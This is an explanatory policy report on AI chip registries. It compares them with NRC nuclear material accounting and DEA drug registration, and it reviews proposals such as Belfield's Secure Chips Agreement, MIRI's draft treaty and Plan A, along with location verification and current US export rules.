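# Nuclear Material Accounting and Controlled-Substance Registration as Models for AI Chip Registries

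## What a chip registry is for and why older regimes are consulted

An AI chip registry is an official record of individual AI chips, their holders and their locations. A registrar updates it whenever a chip changes hands, goes missing or goes out of service. AI policy researchers have proposed such registries so that governments can find smuggled chips and notice when somebody trains an AI model beyond a limit set by law or international agreement. Governments already track other useful but dangerous goods as they pass through private hands. Two American examples are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) accounting for nuclear material and the Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) registration of the people and businesses that handle controlled drugs.

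### Why governments would track chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running large AI models. Many descend from the graphics processors in gaming computers but are a different class of product, and companies usually install them by the thousands in data centers. An essay on chip regulation in the magazine Asterisk put the price of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the most common chips for training, at $10,000 to $40,000 each.

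During training, chips process huge amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers. A training run that occupies 20,000 chips for three months would take a single chip 5,000 years. The largest models are also too big for the memory of one chip or even a few, so developers spread each model over hundreds or thousands of chips. They wire these chips closely together because the chips must constantly exchange results, and delays slow the whole run.

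Demand for computing power has grown quickly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that the computing power behind notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while computing power per dollar had doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the gap by buying more chips. Large machines at the time held tens of thousands of chips, and one that Amazon's cloud business had announced, with 20,000 H100s, would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

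Computing power ("compute") is one of three technical ingredients of an AI model. The other two, data and algorithms, are information, which is easy to copy and cannot be withdrawn once public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are physical equipment. Capacity that one person is using is unavailable to anyone else, and whoever has a chip on their premises can unplug it. Officials can count chips, and each chip model has a known speed and memory.

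Chips also come from very few places. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. According to Asterisk, fewer than two dozen plants can make such chips, and the manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is fairly hard to remove. A registry could therefore start with a complete list of the chips leaving the factories.

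Finding the data centers is less certain. Most are easy to see from the air, but Sastry and colleagues concede that an operator could put one underground or inside another industrial plant, and that knowing a data center's location does not reveal which models run there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that monitors should concentrate on the chips and their supply chain rather than count on finding secret data centers. They expect better methods of training across distant sites to let many smaller data centers act as one, which will make the size of any single building less informative.

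### Missing chips and prohibited training

A government might want a registry for either of two reasons, and they call for different evidence.

One purpose of a chip registry is to catch diversion, the passing of a controlled good from authorized to unauthorized hands or uses. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China, and smugglers have repeatedly evaded the restrictions. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who explains that smugglers can exploit the supply chain because chip designers often do not sell to the final user. A chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, any of whom can divert it. Tavenner also cites one estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with as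 much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from statistical models built on the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, and nobody knows what fraction of the smuggling those cases represent.

To detect diversion, an authority needs to identify each chip and know who holds it and where it is. Scher and Thiergart describe this work as establishing where the chips are on a starting date and then monitoring them. Inspectors can do this with visits, counts and security cameras. Another method is location verification, in which the chip sends timed, signed replies to servers in known places. The timing limits how far the chip can be from each server. This method fails if somebody extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign.

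The other reason for a registry is to catch prohibited training runs, but a violation can occur even when all of that evidence is in order. A chip can stay in its registered rack, in the possession of its registered holder, and still be used in a forbidden run. The holder may not be the one using it. Most people who use AI chips rent time on them from a cloud company, and Chinese firms have rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centers instead of buying them. Heavy use of a large cluster doesn't prove a violation either, since most AI computing power goes to running finished models.

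So the authority must learn something about the work itself. One method that Scher and Thiergart discuss is compute accounting, in which a data center logs what its chips did and lets a verifier check the log, for instance by rerunning parts of the declared work on machines that both sides trust. Ten thousand chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If the operator can show what happened in 7 million of them, the verifier must still judge whether a prohibited run could fit into the remaining 200,000. This is harder when several data centers might pool their unaccounted hours, and also because an operator would be reluctant to show outsiders its most valuable trade secrets. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the mechanisms they had surveyed still needed years of research.

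Policing training depends on tracking chips. A verifier can rely on a total of chip-hours only if it knows about all the chips, and a few thousand unregistered ones would make the total unreliable. A registry of holders and locations is therefore a first step towards policing training, though it cannot do the policing itself. Asterisk also separates the two tasks, proposing a registry for ownership and, in addition, advance registration of large training runs.

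### One chip from factory to scrapping

Regimes that track goods as they pass between private holders follow much the same cycle. An authority approves each holder. The holder records every transfer, periodically counts its stock, reconciles the count with the records and reports losses. Inspectors check compliance, and the authority punishes violations. The section headings of the Controlled Substances Act, the main federal drug statute, follow a similar order: who must register, when the government may deny or revoke a registration, records and reports, order forms, and finally offenses and penalties (GovInfo, 2025).

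In a hypothetical chip registry, the authority checks who the firms handling a chip are and where they will keep their stock, and admits them before the chip is made. When a plant in Taiwan finishes the chip, the maker enters its number in the registry. The chip then goes to a server manufacturer, a distributor, and a cloud company with a data center in Ohio. The sender and the receiver each report every transfer, and the registrar compares the two reports. If the distributor reports sending 1,000 chips and the cloud company reports receiving 996, someone has to explain the difference.

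This time the reports agree. The cloud company began the year with 8,000 chips, received 1,000, our chip among them, and sold 200. Its book inventory, the quantity that should be present according to the records, is 8,800. In December its staff go along the racks reading numbers and find 8,797, which is the physical inventory. The gap between the two is the inventory difference, for which NRC's *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* gives the formula:

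ID = (BI + A − R) − EI

BI is the beginning inventory, A the additions, R the removals and EI the physically determined ending inventory. For the cloud company, the result is (8,000 + 1,000 − 200) − 8,797 = 3. A positive result means something appears to be missing.

The company then looks for the reason for the difference, a step called reconciliation. Our chip is one of the three missing. It failed in August along with another, and a technician sent both back to the maker without telling the bookkeeper. The company corrects its removals to 202, which reduces the difference to one. Nobody can explain the last chip, so the company reports it lost. Inspectors compare the registry with the racks and ask who had keys. The company may be fined if it was careless, or lose its authorization to hold any chips if a manager sold the missing one. The corrected count of 8,797 becomes the opening figure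 for the new year. The nuclear regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules, similarly define beginning inventory as the reconciled physical inventory entered into the books.

Meanwhile the maker repairs the chip and sells it to a university, which must register before taking delivery. Four years later the university passes it to a recycler, who crushes it and certifies the destruction, and the registrar closes the entry. Certification matters because, if holders could remove a chip from the registry just by declaring it destroyed, a false declaration would be the easiest way to hide a working chip.

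The company in this story could expect a difference of zero because chips are separate, identified objects. The NRC expects the same of nuclear sites that possess only items. Any other result at those sites means that an item is lost, diverted or misplaced, or that the bookkeeping is poor. Plants that process loose material normally have a difference other than zero because they must measure the material, and every measurement has some error.

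### The two American regimes

The nuclear regime covers special nuclear material, which in US law means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. It began as bookkeeping for valuable property. In the early years the federal government owned all such material and lent it to scientists and organizations, and the Atomic Energy Commission tracked the loans much as a bank tracks an account, according to NRC's *Material Control and Accounting*. Its staff had to weigh and assay the material because they could not count it. Private companies may now own the material, and the NRC, which took over the commission's regulatory functions, uses the accounting system to guard against theft. The system combines material control, the monitoring that prevents a loss or reveals it soon after it happens, with material accounting, the records, measurements and periodic inventories that reveal a loss later.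 Licensees also report their stocks and transactions to a national database.

Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the basis of the drug regime, to keep medicines available to patients and out of the illicit market. The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) describes two overlapping schemes. The registration provisions require those who work with controlled drugs to register with the DEA and take steps against diversion, and the trafficking provisions set criminal penalties for dealing in the drugs outside that system. Registrants include manufacturers, importers, distributors and pharmacies, as well as the doctors and other professionals who prescribe. The Department of Justice counts over 2 million of them. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration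 Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026), more than 1.9 million are medical practitioners, and the DEA had fewer than 700 diversion investigators to cover them in April 2025.

### Copy one of them, or neither

People who want to model chip registries on nuclear accounting call for licensed holders, a running inventory for each site, regular counts and an authority that requires an explanation for every discrepancy. The appeal comes from an analogy between chips and uranium, which Sastry and colleagues base on the claims that frontier models depend on compute and that governments can feasibly control it. They do not recommend a nuclear-style regime. They list an international chip registry as one of a dozen illustrative mechanisms, and say they disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable.

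Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares chip rules to drug regulation instead. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he defends Plan A, a proposed American-Chinese deal on AI under which chip factories, their customers and data centers would register with the government and submit to inspections. He points out that factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax or Adderall already follow similar rules, and that most people never notice. He grants that doctors and patients find the drug rules maddening and that shortages occur. The comparison is a fair answer to the charge that chip rules would bring on an "Orwellian dystopia", but it does not address whether drug registration catches much diversion.

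Others reject a registry on either model. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called AI chips "omni-use," arguing that enriching uranium is industrial work, while an AI chip is an optimized version of something billions of people own. Another replied that the rules could cover only the optimized version, with a wide enough margin, but admitted that people would then start to test the limit. A critic of both models could still support tracking chips while seeing no use for a central list of every holder. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a bill before Congress in late 2026, the Chip Security Act, that would require chipmakers to track the location of their advanced processors and notify the government of suspected diversion.

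## The chip registries proposed so far and the tracking rules in force

An AI chip registry has to exclude most of the world's processors, so each proposal must define which chips count and how many someone may hold before they must be recorded. The published thresholds vary widely. Under one plan, a company with 2,500 top-end chips could go unrecorded for the first year, while another sets the threshold at sixteen. US law regulates chips mainly when they leave the country.

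### From a directory of owners to a phased agreement

Researchers first wanted a list of chip owners to help check how developers trained AI models. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that software built into AI chips should save occasional snapshots of their work, and that developers should later show how each snapshot belonged to a permitted training run. The snapshots would prove little if a developer could hand over those from 9,000 chips and conceal another 1,000. *OHGOOD*, a later proposal for a chip-tracking body, explains that Shavit's scheme therefore needs a directory of who owns the chips. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues listed an international registry as a possible mechanism, and the research group Convergence Analysis proposed a registration policy for the United States alone.

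*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In the first phase, governments would give each state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier and enter it in a registry. In the second, they would track every transfer of the chips and audit holders at random. The third would add security features to the chips themselves. The fourth would tie the agreement to an International AI Agency that monitors how countries regulate advanced AI. The order is sensible because auditors can start with the registry and site visits, while new hardware features have to wait for new chips.

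Belfield's scheme would penalize noncompliance mainly by restricting access to chips. A country without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced chips, and a company that refused oversight could not build up a large stock. Governments would also halt training runs that broke the rules and might punish the developer and the data center, depending on how much each was to blame.

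Belfield would add audits of how companies use their chips. An auditor sends a cryptographic challenge, a small puzzle, to chips picked at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the operator keeps its trade secrets. A small random sample can be enough. If an operator had secretly put a tenth of its supposedly idle chips to work, fifty challenges would miss all of them only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). But most chips in a commercial data center are busy with legitimate work, so a busy chip is suspicious only if the operator has reported it idle. The auditor therefore needs a usage report to check against, which Belfield wants large data centers to supply.

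Belfield also proposes on-site inspections. Inspectors would check that nobody had tampered with the chips' location tracking or other security features, and that their findings matched the usage reports. The visits could also show that nobody had diverted the chips to a forbidden buyer. He expects the whole set of institutions to take years or decades to build.

### A limit of sixteen chips

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the 2024 survey of verification methods, has since helped draft a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans, perhaps for decades. Scher and the other co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards such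 AI as a threat to human survival.

Their rules measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. These limits are low. Belfield set the threshold for extra scrutiny at 10^26 FLOP, the figure then common in regulation, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about 4 × 10^24.

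A low limit on training requires a low limit on chips, so Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

This limit would make it hard for a small holder to carry out a prohibited run alone. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If half of that capacity goes to useful work, sixteen chips need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. However, they need only about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, the lower threshold, above which a run requires approval. A laboratory with sixteen unmonitored chips could therefore cross that threshold without inspectors being able to detect it.

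The coalition would have to find the chips that companies and individuals already own. Scher and colleagues give this job to police and intelligence agencies, which would combine mandatory reports from holders with sales records, power consumption measurements, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would then have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, at least at first. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later reduce the need for visits and let owners use the chips for more purposes.

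New chips are easier to track because the coalition can start at the factory. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, has a similar draft treaty, with a commentary on its production rules. The commentary suggests monitoring the plants that make the main processor and the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside it, then following the parts through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. Some of these plants also make smartphone chips, but inspectors could tell them from AI chips, which currently have far more high-bandwidth memory and circuits specialized for multiplying matrices.

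Under this treaty, sales of AI chips between member countries would have a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking equipment would not, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that joined, built factories and then withdrew could go on producing chips for much longer. Countries outside the treaty could buy neither chips nor equipment, but they could still rent time on monitored chips in member countries. If monitoring production and stopping smuggling both proved impossible, the drafters would consider banning the manufacture of AI chips.

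Scher and colleagues aim their penalties at countries. A government that defied the agreement would face sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition could ultimately act to disrupt a dangerous project.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction." It is a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and watch each other's chips. The authors put the chance of this happening at 3 to 15 percent, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a long summary published by a Japanese consultancy.

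In the story, registration starts with the largest holders. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, publicly declare their purchases. Their suppliers, including the chip factories, declare their sales, so analysts in many countries can compare the two sets of figures. Within a year the authorities have accounted for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, a threshold Hamamoto puts at about 2,800 H100-equivalents, or $18 million worth. American and Chinese inspectors visit each other's sites, and all new training stops while they fit data centers with devices that can confirm the halt. Companies may keep running their existing models.

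A threshold of 2,800 chips is 175 times MIRI's. On the same assumptions as before, 2,800 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over eight days, so a company too small for Plan A's first-year accounting could carry out a run that Scher and colleagues would ban. MIRI's plan is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, while Plan A would let AI development resume under supervision in 2030 and is mainly meant to prevent either superpower from having a large secret project. Because Plan A's threshold is a percentage of the world's stock of chips, the number a company may hold without reaching it rises as that stock grows.

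After the first year, factories may ship new chips only to licensed customers. Owners who want to resell chips must get permission as well as register, according to Astral Codex Ten. Both countries then move existing chips into licensed data centers, which the other side may audit. Each data center must be very secure against cyberattack and must enter basic facts about its work, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database. The chips would eventually contain software that lets either government halt them. Until that software is ready, the plan relies on cruder off switches.

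Plan A leaves ordinary computers outside the system. It estimates that training one leading model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which even a government could hardly do in secret. Because the exemption depends on consumer hardware staying scarce enough, the plan would act if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. It would either limit production with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

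If one country cheats, the other can threaten its hardware. Hamamoto describes an arrangement in which China builds new data centers in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia, where the other could easily seize or destroy them. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction." The plan provides much less for dealing with smaller offenses. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that it has no settled procedure for the two governments to resolve a dispute before it reached the point of threatening hardware.

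### Whether Plan A would find 98.5 percent of chips

People who describe Plan A often say that it would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The figure comes from Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, attributes it to the plan's supplement on covert projects. Hamamoto checked the plan and its supplements in October 2026 and found a different claim in the main text, where each government is confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power.

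The main text also explains how the authorities reach this result. At first they fail to trace about 1% of sales to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had taken chips out of service. They then use satellite images to find data centers containing half of the missing computing power. To find the remaining 0.5%, the two governments offer money and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

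These numbers may be consistent, because Alexander's figure is for chips and the main text's is for computing power, and an old chip adds much less computing power than a new one. But 98.5% is best cited as Alexander's report of a supplement, and 1% as the figure in the plan itself.

If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the world's stock in the story, the whole stock is 280 million and 1% of it is 2.8 million. The planners accept the risk of this much hidden hardware because they think a covert project of that size would move slowly. Alexander reports their calculation that a country that concealed 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commenter who appears to be one of the planners says that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading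 laboratories had before the deal. The commenter estimates a roughly 10% chance that such a project will match the best human experts before 2040 without being caught, and a roughly 50% chance that the agreement will have collapsed or badly weakened by then.

All of this is based on modeling; no government has tried to find every large stock of AI chips. The planners' estimate of what a search would miss, like the estimates of chip smuggling into China, depends on assumptions about unrecorded sales.

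### How a chip can show where it is

Because inspectors can't visit every rack every week, several proposals rely on location verification between visits. A server sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took.

No signal travels faster than light. If the exchange took t seconds and c is the speed of light, then the distance d between the chip and the server must satisfy

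d ≤ c × t / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 km from the server. Reply times to a second and a third server give two more circles on the map, and the chip must be where all three overlap. A slow network makes a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer, so a smuggler can't cheat by tampering with the connection.

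The test works well only if the server is close to the chips. Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a data center in Kuala Lumpur and wants to be sure they haven't gone on to China. Its server in Singapore is about 300 km from the data center and roughly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southern island province. A reply within 13 milliseconds would rule out Hainan and everything north of it. A reply after 30 milliseconds would be useless, because the chips could be anywhere within 4,500 km, which includes much of eastern China.

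The method doesn't require anyone to visit the chip, and the owner reveals only its general location. But a computer in Kuala Lumpur with a stolen key could keep sending prompt, correctly signed replies long after the chip had left. If the replies stop, it is also hard to tell whether the chip has been smuggled out or switched off. Any law that relied on the method would have to specify how long a chip can go without replying before its owner must explain.

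Location verification can't replace the registry's other records. It can show which region a chip is in, but not which of two data centers in the same city holds it, or whether its owner has sold it to a company nearby. Knowing the region may be enough for an authority worried about smuggling to China, but an authority that wants to total each holder's chips will still need reports of transfers and someone to count the chips.

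### What American law requires now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, administers American export controls and wrote most of the existing rules on AI chips. In January 2026 the Trump administration attached new conditions to the sale of certain AI chips to China. Astral Codex Ten lists five of them.

Chipmakers must check their customers' identities, much as banks do, and show that those customers check their own customers. They must certify that their customers have promised not to disclose the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of any AI trained on the chips without informing the US government. They must also certify that their customers' customers physically secure the chips against theft. Finally, they must submit the chips to an independent laboratory, which confirms that the chips are no more powerful than reported.

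According to a paper from Fudan University, BIS guidance expects exporters and buyers to show that the buyer was in business before October 2022, when the United States introduced its main chip restrictions, because a younger firm might be a shell company. They must also confirm where the money came from and whether the buyer's ultimate owner has links to an embargoed country.

These rules resemble Plan A less than Alexander suggests when he argues that they already go a substantial part of the way to it. They bind companies that want to sell chips to China, and they apply chiefly at the time of sale. None of the rules he lists requires a holder to report that a chip has broken down, moved or disappeared a year later. An American cloud company that buys chips for a data center in Ohio has no duties under them.

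In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft of a much broader BIS export rule, which would have made even close allies invest in American data centers before they could buy large quantities of chips. It withdrew the draft on March 13 without giving a reason, as Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) reported.

The Chip Security Act would do more to follow chips after their sale. Members of the House and Senate introduced similar versions in May 2025. Both would require export-controlled chips to have some means of location verification, in addition to requiring reports of suspected diversion. The White House recommended location verification in its AI Action Plan that July. According to Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025), a spokesman for Senator Tom Cotton, who introduced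 the Senate version, welcomed the recommendation and called location verification a vital part of the bill. The plan's recommendations, 103 by the count in Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), do not bind chipmakers. The bill was still before Congress in late 2026.

So far as public sources show, the United States has no domestic register of AI chips. It came closest under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Belfield, writing while the order was in force, says it required companies to notify the government about large American data centers. Officials would have learned where the biggest concentrations of chips were, but would not have had a list of the chips themselves. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that BIS "maintain visibility into sales of US chips",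 but this too is only advice. Today the cloud company in Ohio can buy 10,000 chips from an American seller, and no federal registrar requires it to record where they are, count them each year or report any it can't find.

| Design or rule | Chips that count | Holder threshold | What triggers an update | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | State-of-the-art AI chips | Large data centers, for usage reports | Each change of custody | Auditors at random; later, regulators |
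| MIRI draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents | More than 16 H100-equivalents kept together | Production or sale; discovery of an existing stock | Coalition inspectors with continuous access |
| Plan A (Hamamoto) | Specialized AI chips; consumer devices exempt | Purchases above 10,000 H100-equivalents, then 0.001% of world computing power (about 2,800) | Purchase, sale or resale | American and Chinese inspectors, at each other's sites |
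| January 2026 export conditions (Astral Codex Ten) | Certain chips for sale to China | Any buyer in China | The export itself | An independent laboratory tests the chips; the seller certifies the rest |
| Chip Security Act, not yet law (Fudan University) | Export-controlled chips | None | A sign of diversion | The chipmaker, which notifies the government |

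## The case for copying nuclear material accounting

A university laboratory that receives two grams of plutonium must report it to a national database within ten days and then declare every year what it still has. Supporters of a nuclear-style registry want similar records for chips.

### Why chips might be like uranium

The hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is obtaining the uranium or plutonium. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that designing and assembling the bomb is simple by comparison, which is a major reason international inspectors concentrate on the material. Belfield thinks governments could control AI through advanced chips in the same way. He calls the analogy between training a model and enriching uranium "highly suggestive" because each needs an ingredient that is hard to produce and that a government could regulate.

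Belfield also argues that chips would be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each of the dual-use goods overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. The relevant chips also make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced. He thinks a registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

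This comparison makes chips look slightly easier to control than they are, because Belfield compares the full range of nuclear goods with the narrowest steps of the chip supply chain. It also counts producers, while smugglers can get chips from distributors and resellers. None of the six companies is mainly in either business. To address this, Belfield proposes a chain of custody that makes the last recorded holder of a diverted chip responsible for it, which gives distributors a good reason to check their customers.

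The nuclear regime is strict partly because the loss of even a small amount of material could do grave harm. The NRC's toughest accounting rules begin at two kilograms of plutonium. How serious a small loss of chips would be depends on how much computing power a dangerous training run takes. If the limit is as low as MIRI's, a thief with 2,800 H100s could quickly exceed it. But Belfield says the largest training runs of 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents. He expects random audits to catch diversion because a data center capable of such a run needs a great many chips. If he is right, the loss of a few thousand chips matters much less, and accounting as strict as the nuclear regime's is harder to justify.

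Baker offers historical evidence that governments could make such a system work. His study covers agreements that stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, agreements that limited American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each main obstacle to verifying an AI treaty, he asks whether governments have ever overcome one as hard. For example, companies may not want to reveal where their data centers are, but nearly all countries have disclosed the sites of their nuclear energy facilities, and the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He estimates that inspecting data centers would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had about $150 million for verification in 2022.

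He also explains why it helps to make people declare what they have, even if some of them lie. Suppose a company reports only that it owns 50,000 chips. To prove this false, an inspector would have to know about most of its sites. If the company must report the number at each site, a visit to one site may be enough. Serial numbers also have precedents, since several American-Soviet treaties used them to help detect the diversion of missiles, and the IAEA uses them to track fuel assemblies.

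Baker's conclusion depends on researchers first developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing what they compute, and on governments building a limited verification system that they could expand later. He thinks these preparations could turn the problem "from unprecedented to historically manageable." He also observed in 2023 that AI security was a fairly low priority for governments, which made them less likely to accept costly checks.

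*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of governing AI through hardware and describes a chip registry as "analogous to nuclear material accountancy." Ansari rates registries as near-term, meaning they require engineering work but no fundamental research. This rating is one author's reading of the literature. Ansari cites Belfield and Baker for the nuclear analogy, so the three works provide less independent support for the analogy than they seem to.

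### Who has to keep accounts

Baker's evidence comes from agreements between governments, but a government can report its nuclear material only if it makes its operators keep track of it. In the United States, the rules for private operators are in part 74 of title 10 of the federal regulations. eCFR's *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* (1985) gives the text with amendments up to June 2026. The accounting duties described here are not affected by the December 2025 change to a section on binding interpretations or the March 2026 change to reactor exemptions.

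The duty to report starts at one gram of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235. Anyone licensed to have more than 350 grams must also take a physical inventory at least once a year. Further rules depend on how useful the material would be for building a bomb, which the NRC calls its strategic significance. The NRC sorts material into three categories, with Category I the most dangerous.

To add up different materials, the NRC converts them to a common unit. For Category I the formula is

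grams = (grams of U-235) + 2.5 × (grams of U-233 + grams of plutonium)

and the threshold is 5,000. Only U-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium enriched to 20% or more, counts towards it. Two kilograms of plutonium are enough, because 2.5 × 2,000 = 5,000. The H100-equivalent does the same job for chips, with one difference. The weights in the nuclear formula can stay the same for decades, while a chip registrar would have to assign a weight to every new model.

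| | Category III (low significance) | Category II (moderate) | Category I (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a qualifying amount | 10 kg of U-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10% | More than 1 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, or more than 500 g of plutonium | 5 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 2 kg of plutonium |
| Longest time between physical inventories | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |
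| Must detect falsified records | No explicit requirement | By one insider, or two in collusion | By one insider, or two in collusion |
| Longest time between independent reviews | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |

The regime covers few organizations. NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations*, which uses figures from about 2020, counts 157 that had to keep records under part 74. Two were in Category I, none were in Category II, three came under the rules for low-significance material, and one came under the rules for enrichment plants. The other 151, which included reactors, had only the general duties and spent an estimated 40 hours a year each on their records. The NRC estimated that record-keeping and reporting cost about $2.5 million a year for all 157 combined. The full cost of nuclear accounting is higher, because this estimate excludes expenses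 such as the instruments that weigh and analyze the material.

### The control plan and the people behind it

Before getting a license to use material in any of the three categories, a company must submit a "fundamental nuclear material control plan" describing how it will meet each requirement. (In Category III, this applies only above a further minimum.) The NRC reviews the plan, and after it is approved, inspectors check whether the company is following it. The regulations mostly specify what the system must be able to detect and let the company propose how to detect it.

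An acceptable plan is long. The NRC's guide to Category II plans, *Acceptable Standard Format and Content for the Fundamental Nuclear Material Control Plan*, has separate chapters on measurements, statistics, physical inventories, seals, comparisons between shippers and receivers, and the investigation of possible losses. The NRC also asks for a description of the company's organization because it wants to know who does the counting.

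In every category, the people who keep the accounts must be independent of those responsible for production. A production manager with a deadline has a motive to explain away a discrepancy, especially if the alternative is to stop the line. The company must also divide the key tasks among different people. In a chip company, this would mean the sales team couldn't approve its own transfer records, and the engineers running a cluster couldn't certify how many chips were in it.

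For Categories I and II, the system must be able to detect false records that could hide a diversion. It has to work against a single insider in any position and against two people colluding. In Category II, at least one of the two has authorized access to the material. In Category I, one person has accounting duties and the other has responsibility or control in both the accounting and the physical security systems. Someone who both entered a shipment and confirmed its arrival could conceal a theft alone, so companies need to give these jobs to different people and compare their records.

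These checks protect an honest company from dishonest staff. They would catch a data center manager and a bookkeeper who secretly sold chips and wrote them off as broken. They are much weaker against a company whose management has decided to cheat, since management appoints the accountants. If an AI developer started a prohibited training run, its management would probably be behind it. A chip registry could copy the separation of duties, but it would also need outsiders to test the company's reports.

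### Two reports for every shipment

The sender of nuclear material must file a report by the close of business on the next working day. The receiver has ten days, which gives it time to unpack and measure the shipment. Both reports go to the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, a national database that the Department of Energy maintains. The database has processed reports from nuclear sites since 1965. The NRC uses it to project how much material should be at each site, and the government relies on it to meet its treaty reporting obligations.

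The two reports won't always agree, because the sender and receiver use different instruments. In Category III, the receiver must resolve a difference if it exceeds both 500 grams of U-235 and twice the combined standard error, a measure of the likely error in the two measurements. A shipment that arrives 400 grams short therefore requires no explanation if all the containers are there. Chips need no such allowance, because if two counts disagree, at least one report is wrong.

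The nuclear database became inaccurate over a period of years. NRC's *Regulatory Improvements to the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System*, a 2008 rule, describes the problems. In 2001, auditors found that the Department of Energy could not fully account for material it had lent or leased to NRC licensees. A 2003 audit at the NRC also raised concerns about the database's accuracy. The NRC then asked all account holders to report what they held, and its staff visited some sites to compare the reports with the actual stock. They learned that some licensees had not submitted or updated an inventory for years, or even decades.

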